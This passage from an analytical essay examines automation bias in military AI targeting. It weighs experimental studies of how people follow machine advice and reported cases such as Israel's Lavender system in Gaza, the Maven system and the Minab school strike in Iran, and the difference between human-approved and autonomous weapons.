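Automation bias can produce two kinds of mistake. An analyst makes an error of commission if he accepts the software's label of a farmer as a fighter even though the video shows the man mending a fence. He makes an error of omission if he never looks at the house beside a targeted truck because the software raised no alert about people inside. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject correct machine advice. For example, an analyst might dismiss an accurate warning that children are present because he can't see any.

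Following a machine's advice isn't a bias in itself. If the software is right 95% of the time and the analyst 70% of the time, the analyst will usually be right to defer to it when they disagree. Researchers know the right answers in an experiment, as they usually don't in a war, so they can tell who relied on the machine too much or too little.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether an aeroplane in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they had ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. Some of the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden.

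In each round, the participant gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was correct. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having completed extensive testing and training or as still undergoing them.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Many had good reason to want help, since the average practice score was 2.65 out of 5 and random guessing would average 2.5. They followed a well-tested human slightly more readily than a well-tested algorithm, but preferred the algorithm when neither adviser had finished training.

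How often people followed the AI also depended on how much they knew about it. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. In their model, people at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. These rates count every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the highest rate doesn't by itself show which group made the most mistakes.

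### Cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured mistakes using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

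| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Rounds in which the person switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Adjusted estimate, for rounds with wrong AI advice only | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last two rows differ mainly because they use different denominators. The 9.0% and 3.9% include rounds in which the advice was correct, when following it could not cause an error. The adjusted figures leave those rounds out, which roughly doubles both rates because the AI was wrong about half the time. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, but this makes little difference. The higher pair is more useful to a commander who wants to know how often staff will follow wrong advice from a machine.

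Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure almost certainly overstates their distrust of the machine. The cadets played 516 rounds, received correct advice in only about 258, and were counted as rejecting it in 229. If all 229 were refusals to correct a mistake, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. Yet they had got 77% right during practice. In most of the 229 rounds, they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

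They suggest that the cadets did better because of their training in decision-making and AI, but say they can't prove it. In the adjusted analysis, knowing more about AI did not predict who would resist wrong advice, which casts doubt on this explanation. The civilians had also taken the survey in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. Overall, cadets changed their answers only a little more than half as often as civilians. Since a person who ignored all advice would never show this kind of automation bias, some of the cadets' advantage may have come from a general reluctance to change their answers.

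### Kill decisions with random advice

Participants relied on the machine far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). After a reminder that mistakes could kill children, they played drone operators for 12 rounds. In each round, they saw eight grey pictures in succession for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemy fighters or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

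The robot told participants it could be wrong. Its advice was in fact random and contradicted them half the time. When it did, the 135 people in the laboratory experiment reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and the 423 people in a second, online experiment did so in 67.3%. Participants changed their decisions about whether to fire at similar rates.

In the laboratory, people's first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot contradicted them. Online, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. This can happen because random contradictions are right only when the person is wrong, which is 35% of the time for a participant whose first answers are right 65% of the time.

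The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants gave way to a humanoid robot in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box in 65.1%. Their confidence in their own answers mattered more, as those who stood by their answers had rated it at about 67 out of 100 beforehand, compared with 50 for those who gave way. Encouragingly, participants in both experiments were harder to persuade to kill than to hold fire, since they were less likely to reverse an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy".

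These percentages aren't directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3%. Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot contradicted the participant, whereas the cadets' figure includes rounds in which a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI. The tasks also differed in a way that could explain much of the gap. A cadet could compare the aircraft's tail with the guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second. An approver who must decide whether a truck driver belongs to an armed group is often closer to the position of Holbrook's participants, because membership isn't visible.

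Holbrook and colleagues emphasize that their task didn't resemble real military procedure and wasn't particularly stressful. They also didn't recruit people with military expertise, but they recommend that future studies do so.

### What soldiers do, and what they say they trust

The largest experiment with military personnel found algorithm aversion, the reverse of what Holbrook and colleagues had found. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a detailed replica of a decision-support system for targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel produced strong evidence of this aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

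In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky (2026) gives more detail about what appears to be the same study, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but giving them more detailed information removed this difference. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

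This is good evidence that soldiers won't approve everything a computer suggests, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a biased system's mistakes. Suppose an officer approves 60% of the strikes that human analysts propose and 50% of those that software proposes. He is warier of the software, but he might still approve its wrong targets as often as its right ones. Soldiers may also behave differently in war than in a survey, and press reports from Gaza describe very hurried approvals.

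More detail about a recommendation could help an approver or mislead him. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. But if the screen justified the choice of a delivery driver by listing three suspicious features of his phone records, the list might just make the driver look guiltier. Kahn and colleagues warn that some explanations, such as simplistic ones, can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

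Other research on American officers measures their trust in AI rather than how they respond to a wrong recommendation. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 using a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random to show which features affect their judgments. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations.

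An earlier article, Lushenko (2024), *Trust but verify*, reported that service members generally doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in an imaginary war against a near-equal rival. Lushenko varied nine features of the technology, as he explained in the version that the Modern War Institute published. But in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers may approve such technologies even when they don't trust them. Approving a technology isn't the same as approving a strike, but the warning is a reason not to treat a survey of attitudes as a measure of what approvers will do.

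It is also possible that soldiers pay little attention to the machine. A paper for the Australian Army Research Centre describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra asked people to decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. According to an article for the same centre on experiments with decision-support tools, both optimists and pessimists overlook the possibility that such tools have little or no effect on people's choices.

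### What nobody has tested

In both the aircraft and the drone experiments, participants formed their own judgement before they saw any advice. A real approver may open a file already labelled "fighter" and never form a separate view. The experiments didn't measure how well people perform when they see the machine's advice first, and their performance could be worse in that case.

The wrong advice was also random, so it didn't affect any particular group more than others. Developer bias is likely to be harder to catch than a stray mistake, because the approver may share the assumption behind it. Dependable software may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a system were right about almost everyone except delivery drivers,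 its users might be least alert when it assessed a driver.

The experiments also did not test errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues point out that participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answers. The results therefore do not show whether a commander would think to look for a family that the software had failed to detect.

Researchers could test all of this fairly cheaply with the aircraft task. They could program the AI to label one friendly type of aircraft as hostile every time, show half the participants its answer before they gave their own, and sometimes have it miss an aircraft plainly visible in the picture. It would be harder to reproduce fatigue, pressure from superiors and the knowledge that a mistake will kill somebody.

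### An airliner in 1988 and two Patriot accidents in 2003

Accidents involve pressure that surveys lack, but their causes are harder to separate. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. They cite the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can cause.

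Research on confusing interface design, cited in the ICRC study, suggests another explanation. If the crew read the correct information and refused to believe it, they made a user error that can fairly be called algorithm aversion. But if the display made the information easy to miss or misread, the crew may not have knowingly rejected anything, and the display's designers share the blame. Both could have happened at once, and in either case the correct data in the system did not save the airliner.

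In 2003, the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, was involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. An error in an automated decision aid set off a chain of human and machine failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

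The wrong identification was a technical failure. Relying on automated settings was an organisational choice that the crews may have had little power to change. Accepting the result was a user error only to the extent that the crews had the time and information to recognise the mistake. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue, about AI in general, that if staff are following standing procedures when they trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders and not with an individual operator's bias.

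Telling crews to trust their machines more might have saved the passengers in 1988, but it would not have prevented the deaths in 2003. Approvers need a way to know when the machine is likely to be wrong.

### What helps an approver

Holbrook and colleagues suggest having approvers reach their own judgement before they see the machine's, either by requiring a period of deliberation before any advice appears or by showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think analytically reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. The drone experiments did not test this remedy for decisions about killing. However, Holbrook's participants all committed to an answer first, and most still changed their answers when the robot contradicted them, so judging first is not sufficient.

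If approvers judged each case before seeing the software's advice, an army could at least record their answers from before and after. If it later learned who some of the candidates really were, it could count how often approvers had abandoned a correct judgement, and check whether they did so more often for delivery drivers than for other people. But an approver can judge first only if he has time to examine the evidence himself, before the software has summarised it.

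Independent sources have better support. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs for reducing automation bias encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. The original aircraft experiment also offers a little support, since people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time and could see less of the aircraft.

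The cadets' results suggest that training might help, but neither aircraft study assigned people at random to receive it. In Horowitz and Kahn's data, people with a modest background in AI followed its advice more readily than people with almost none, so a short course could make wary soldiers overconfident. Researchers could test the effect of training by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group of soldiers, then giving the whole group the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

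Telling people how accurate a machine is can also change how much they rely on it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes studies in which people learn about a machine by working with it. In one, participants used an automated aid to sort production-line items into faulty and sound, and saw the true answer after each decision. Across such studies, people were more willing to trust accurate machines than inaccurate ones. Staff who approve strikes seldom get such prompt or reliable feedback, so they have to depend on what others tell them about the system.

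What people are told about an adviser can influence them even when it is wrong. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when told it was still in training. Kahn and colleagues had set the correctness of the advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more reliable than the other. They see the difference in the cadets' responses as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond sensibly to the information they had. An army could mislead well-trained people in the same way by giving them an accuracy figure from another district, or an average that hides how badly the system treats one group.

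## What is known from Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used decision-support systems to choose targets at great speed, while insisting that people make the final decision. These wars involve the fatigue and pressure that the experiments leave out. But neither military has published its software's scores or error rates, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officers and officials who spoke to journalists.

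### Three Israeli systems

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the Lavender software was meant to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people. The software learned from data about known members, looked for similar people, and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100.

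Of the other two systems, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and facilities to bomb. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people whom Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families, according to a summary in The Conversation. The system doesn't assess whether they are fighters. If Lavender marked the wrong man, an accurate alert that he had come home would only help the army kill him, probably along with his family.

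### What the developers chose and what commanders chose

The most direct evidence of developer bias in either war concerns Lavender's labels. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data science team that trained the system, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and that the training data included civil defence workers, who fight fires and rescue people from rubble. A system trained on such examples will tend to flag other people whose phone records resemble a rescue worker's. If the source is right, the developers' labels biased the system against an occupation, much as the scoring did against the delivery drivers in the invented district. But he is one unnamed person, and he did not say how many rescue workers were in the data or how many people the system flagged because of them.

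Officers said that the number of people on the list kept changing with the army's definition of an operative, and that pressure for more targets led staff to lower the score threshold. When the definition widened, police officers and civil defence workers appeared on the list. It is unclear whether commanders knew that the additional names might include rescue workers, and therefore whether including them was command policy.

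The one accuracy figure commanders had came from about two weeks into the war, when staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. The true number could be higher, because a checker who shared the developers' loose definition would have counted a civil defence worker as correctly marked.

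Permission to kill bystanders probably mattered more than any of this. According to Abraham's sources, the army allowed strikes that it expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior fighter. Suppose it bombed 100 people marked as junior fighters, and 10 of them were civilians. If each strike also killed two bystanders, far below the limit, the strikes would kill 200 bystanders and 10 misidentified targets. Even perfect identification would prevent few of these deaths.

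The officers said the software that counted those bystanders started from the number of people who lived in a house before the war, then reduced it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half were thought to have left, a house of ten was counted as five, even if all ten were still there. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that officers often estimated a building's occupancy from phone activity across a wider area, which has much the same weakness.

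Both methods can badly miscount the people in the house the army is going to bomb, even when their total for the neighbourhood is correct. Suppose ten families of ten live on a street, each in its own house, and five families leave. The software counts five people in every house, which gives the correct total of 50, but five houses are empty and five hold ten people each. An army that waits for a man to come home to his family will mostly strike the full houses, so its estimates will be about half what they should be. Displaced relatives moving in would make the error worse. This would be developer bias because developers chose the formula, although commanders decided to rely on it without watching the houses first.

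### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military denied much of this in April 2024, saying that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. In a statement that June, it said that its data systems help analysts and don't select targets by themselves.

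In April 2024, the Guardian reported on a February 2023 talk by the head of data science at Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit. He described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups by their similarity to known ones, which is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that any system makes such predictions. He also said that people make the decisions, which fits the rest of the military's account.

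The Washington Post's account of December 2024 used different sources, some of them former senior officers. When the army ran low on targets it had compiled before the war, it used the Gospel to produce hundreds more. The Post also reported an internal audit which found that some of the military's Arabic-language software misinterpreted slang. Hamas members sometimes said "watermelon" when they meant a bomb, and the software couldn't distinguish them from people talking about fruit. A system that treated the word as suspicious would be biased against people who sell fruit, but the Post did not report that anyone was bombed because of this error. The military replied that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

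### Were the reviews really 20 seconds long?

One officer told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The armed groups have no women in their fighting ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. This check can catch a phone that a fighter has passed on to his sister, but not a male rescue worker whom Lavender flagged because of its training labels. If 10 of every 100 people on the list are civilians and two of those 10 are women, the check removes the two women and leaves eight civilians among the remaining 98 people.

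Kahn and colleagues, who ran the experiment with West Point cadets, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds probably misdescribed the process, and that the results reflected confidence levels commanders had accepted. They could be right about the process, since a twenty-second review might have been the last of several steps, after other staff had examined the file. But +972's sources said the army did not require officers to check the machine's reasons or the raw intelligence behind them. The Israeli military's description of its rules doesn't show how reviews were done either, because it covers what analysts are supposed to do. Records of when each officer opened a file, and what was in it, would be much better evidence.

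The second part is persuasive about how many mistakes the army made, since commanders who accept 90% accuracy also accept a one-in-ten error rate. It is less persuasive about who those mistakes affected. A commander who is told only the overall accuracy rate doesn't know whether the error rate is higher for rescue workers, and so can't be said to have accepted a higher risk for them.

Later reporting adds information about the war as a whole but little about the software. In August 2025 +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May, equal to about 17% of the roughly 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health authorities had counted by then. The military disputed the figures, and the database would leave out fighters whose names weren't known. Even if the figures are right, they don't show how many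 of the others died because Lavender wrongly marked someone as a fighter and how many died because they lived near a fighter it had marked correctly.

### Maven and the first day of the war with Iran

The American system is slightly better documented. Palantir, a data analytics company, built the Maven Smart System, which draws on more than 150 data sources. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes it as classifying targets, recommending weapons and assembling strike packages. Claude, the model at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, reportedly works inside it, ranking targets by importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. If so, a military lawyer might begin with an argument for the strike written by part of the system that proposed it. Nobody has published these drafts, so it isn't possible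 to say whether Claude leaned towards approving strikes.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, says that Maven suggested targets in Iran, gave their coordinates and ranked them by priority. Five people told the Post that Israel also uses Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions.

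The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 5,500 by 11 March. It is hard to tell from these numbers how long anyone spent on each target, because much of the work came earlier. American planners had prepared for a war with Iran for decades, and the Israeli military said that the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. Staff also added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks before the strikes began. The danger with old targets was that nobody had checked them properly since a careful review years earlier. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that this may have happened.

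### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

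The fullest account of what went wrong is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation based largely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. It reports that at least 123 of the dead were children. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch, but the American targeting database still classified the site as military.

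At least one American analyst had noticed the changes and, in 2019, recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database, so the note never reached the people planning strikes. Staff then entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

Several people had a chance to catch the mistake after that. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on some targets was badly out of date, for "expediency". The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Hegseth had cut the civilian-harm prevention teams by about 90%, leaving Central Command with one such specialist instead of ten. None of these specialists reviewed the site. Their review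 wasn't compulsory, and the officials don't know whether it would have saved the school, but mapping the civilians around a target was part of their job.

The latest official finding came from the UN mission in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. On Minab, the mission said that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The finding isn't binding. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its own report, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

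### What is established about AI's part

In March, former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because they had supplied Maven with stale data. A Ukrainian drone maker said much the same to Military Times, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. They were right about the data, but later accounts make it harder to blame humans alone. Officials from the inquiry say that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

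| Question | What people have reported | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI first identify the school as a target? | Probably not, since the wrong classification was years old when staff fed the site into Maven | Who last reviewed the record, and when |
| Did Maven recommend the site? | Officials say it emerged among the recommended first-day targets | Its rank, and the reasons for that rank |
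| Did Claude affect the recommendation? | Press reports say Claude ranked targets in general | Anything Claude produced about this site |
| Did staff trust the software too much? | Officials in the inquiry say some did | How many, and why they expected Maven to catch stale data |
| Did a person approve the strike? | American procedure requires it | Who approved it, and what that person saw |

Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but he was giving an opinion. Accounts of the intended target also differ. One person told the Post that the building was on the list as a factory, and another said there was an arms depot in the same area. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, an early CNN report, says that Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information supplied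 by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. So even if Maven passed the coordinates on, people seem to have made the mistake in them.

As far as anyone has shown, Maven relied on the database to identify the building. Nobody has claimed that the software mistook a playground for a naval base, so its accuracy at recognising objects, which Military Times puts at roughly 60%, is not relevant here.

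Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users of such tools often expect things the contract doesn't promise. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the feature said it has already caught some anomalies. It was therefore possible to build the check that staff thought they had, though this doesn't establish that the new feature would have flagged the school.

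Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Minab fits that warning in one respect, since the required human approval did not prevent the strike on the school. But a person using a paper map from 2012 could have approved the same strike without AI.

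### Why it is hard to prove what the software did

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. After a notable strike, analysts normally conduct a full review of the satellite pictures and other intelligence. Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, as of early July, nobody had ordered one for Minab. Three sources said that Central Command had also restricted the interviews with people involved to a handful of officers. An American official told CNN that the independent inquiry replaced the usual review and needed more time because the failures went back years. Both secrecy and the reasons the official gave could have played a part. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report on the strike until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran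 school strike past November midterms*, and both houses of Congress were considering laws to force its release.

Releasing every document might still not show whether AI was used in a strike. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Anna Hehir (2026) writes that when people asked the Pentagon about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Hehir, who works for a group that wants tighter rules on AI weapons, does not quote the Pentagon's statement. If her account is accurate, the most likely explanation is that nobody kept a record linking the software's output to the strikes, though the Pentagon may also have had reasons not to investigate thoroughly.

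The commentary in War on the Rocks contrasts this with the Kabul strike of 2021, where investigators could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. To do the same for a strike that used AI, investigators would need the version of the software in use, the data it received, its score or ranking for the target, and a copy of the approver's screen. They would also need to know what the approver opened and for how long. An army that doesn't save these records at the time can't recreate them afterwards, particularly if the supplier has since changed the software, as Palantir has with Maven.

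The records of one strike are not enough to identify developer bias. The complete file on Minab would show why the school was on the target list, but not whether the system tends to list schools. To learn that, investigators would have to review all of the roughly 1,000 targets from the first day, including those where nothing went wrong, count how many had outdated classifications, and determine what stood on those sites by 2026.

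### Bias, haste and old data

Stale data becomes developer bias if the system treats every old classification as current, because the risk then always falls on people who live, work or study where a military site used to be. A single record that an analyst forgot to update is not developer bias. In Minab, a medical clinic also stood on the old compound, behind walls added by 2022. Someone who wrote Maven's requirements may have assumed that the database was up to date, or may have left that problem to another system. Either could count as a developer's choice. Nobody has published the requirements, so this is a hypothesis that fits the facts. The reported warnings count against it to some extent, because if the platform flagged the data as old and commanders carried on anyway, the fault was mostly theirs.

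The system that held the 2019 note is a similar case. Someone designed or bought it without a link to the targeting database. That choice kept a correction from reaching the people who needed it, but it might equally have kept new targets off the list, so the overall direction of its bias is unknown.

One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what more time would have changed. With another month and its full team of civilian-harm specialists, Central Command might well have noticed a football pitch visible in commercial satellite images. In Gaza, longer reviews would have caught some mistakes, such as confusing two men with the same name. But an analyst who had learned to call a rescue worker a Hamas operative could have studied the man's file for a month and still approved the strike.

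## What changes when no human approves the shot

A person had to approve the strikes in Gaza and Minab, however hurried the review. An autonomous weapon fires without that approval. For example, the program that labelled the white pickup truck "hostile" could run on the drone itself, and the drone could fire as soon as the label appeared.

When no human approves a strike on a truck, the developers' assumptions about trucks take effect unchecked. A human approver could have noticed that the driver had stopped to give two schoolchildren a lift, and could have refused the strike for a reason nobody had written into the software. While the approver was deciding, the driver might have got out and raised his hands. If the strike turned out to be a mistake, an investigator could have asked the approver why they allowed it.

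These losses don't always matter equally. A delay that saves the driver could kill a ship's crew when a missile is seconds away. Human judgement also fails. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan when radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close. He authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls telling his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Human approval didn't prevent the mistake, but it was clear who had made it.

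### The invented district without an approver

At the higher threshold, the software in the invented district lists 2,410 people, of whom 610 are civilians. If the army attacks everyone on the list without review, it hits all 610. If the approver who shares the software's assumptions reviews the list first and the army attacks everyone he leaves on it, it hits 308 civilians, so his review spares 302. The developers' choices put the other 308 on the list, and his review did not remove them.

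Both totals include ordinary mistakes as well as the bias against the delivery drivers in group B. The last row of the table isolates the bias by subtracting the number of drivers the army would hit if those drivers faced only group A's risk.

| | No approver | Approver shares the system's assumptions | Approver has independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians attacked | 610 | 308 | 122 |
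| Civilians saved by review | 0 | 302 | 488 |
| Drivers attacked | 160 | 128 | 32 |
| Drivers attacked because their risk is higher than group A's | 120 | 112 | 24 |

If the approver who shares the software's assumptions were removed, 302 more civilians would die. Nearly all of those deaths would come from mistakes that have little to do with the bias against drivers, and the drivers' extra toll would rise by only eight. Removing the approver with independent evidence would lead to 488 more deaths, 96 of them from the bias.

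The approver who shares the assumptions spares 302 civilians, but he also lets 90 fighters go. Leaving aside the time review takes, the army would do better without him only if sparing a fighter were more than about 3.4 times as bad as hitting a civilian (302 ÷ 90).

Lowering the threshold gives a human approver a longer list to check, but without an approver it means attacking another 610 civilians, so an engineer's setting directly determines how many people die. The army can also attack as fast as its supply of weapons allows, since nobody has to spend half an hour on each name.

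### A wider reach or a shorter path to harm

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only during the mission, while decision-support systems can contribute to every phase. Their use in setting high-level goals is probably still more aspiration than reality.

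A bias in advisory software can affect more decisions than a bias in a weapon that fires without human approval, but the weapon's bias can lead to a death more directly. Biased software can influence whom the army puts on the list, which weapon it chooses, and whether assessors afterwards record a dead driver as a fighter. As Blanchard and Bruun explain, a weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack him unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake in advisory software does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. They sensibly describe the software's risk as indirect "in principle", because if an approver accepts nearly every recommendation, the software's mistakes can lead to harm almost as directly.

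The remedies differ too. For advisory software, the remedy depends mainly on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore it. For a weapon, people have to set controls before launch or be able to intervene afterwards.

A crew can sometimes switch a system between requiring human approval and firing without it. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it automatically. If the developers have misjudged what an enemy missile looks like on radar, the mistake is present in both modes, but in manual mode the operator has a chance to catch it.

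An army can also run both risks in one attack. Advisory software might report that a valley is full of fighters, and a commander might then send an autonomous weapon to search it. If the same labellers prepared the data for both systems, the weapon could repeat the software's mistake and so appear to confirm its report.

### Four cases that separate the risks

| Case | Can developers' bias decide who is hit? | Does a person judge this target now? | Who answers for the choice of target? |
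|---|---|---|---|
| A perfectly accurate, unbiased weapon with no approver | No | No | Nobody, though a commander answers for the launch |
| A biased recommender with an attentive approver | Yes, if the approver shares the assumption or can't see the error | Yes | The approver |
| The same recommender with an approver given 20 seconds | Yes, more often | Barely | The approver, on paper |
| A ship's automatic defence, limited to incoming missiles | Only if something else fits the description of a missile | No | The captain who switched it on |

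Some people would object to a weapon that fires without human approval even if it were perfect, because nobody would have decided to kill that particular person at that moment. A perfect weapon would never mistake a civilian for a fighter, would recognise every surrender, and would fire only when no bystander was near. No engineer can build one, but if it existed, objections based on mistakes or bias would not apply to it.

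Some people would worry that a weapon acting without human approval would lack mercy, which is a separate concern from developer bias. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, recalls a girl of about five or six who circled his team on an Afghan mountainside with her goats, apparently scouting for the Taliban. He writes that the law would have allowed the team to shoot her, but that nobody suggested it. On his reading of the law, a weapon that followed it perfectly would have killed her.

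A rule that requires a human decision can be fully obeyed without removing the bias. Suppose biased software recommends targets to an attentive approver who spends half an hour on each file, can say no, and signs his name. The army could still hit 128 delivery drivers, because the approver finds their phone records as suspicious as the software does.

Both objections apply when the approver has 20 seconds to review a candidate. He may notice that the candidate is a woman, but he won't find out that a man delivers parcels. Anyone who wants a human decision out of respect for the person targeted should be dissatisfied too, since the approver has considered little about the man beyond his score. The objections are weaker if other staff have already examined the file properly.

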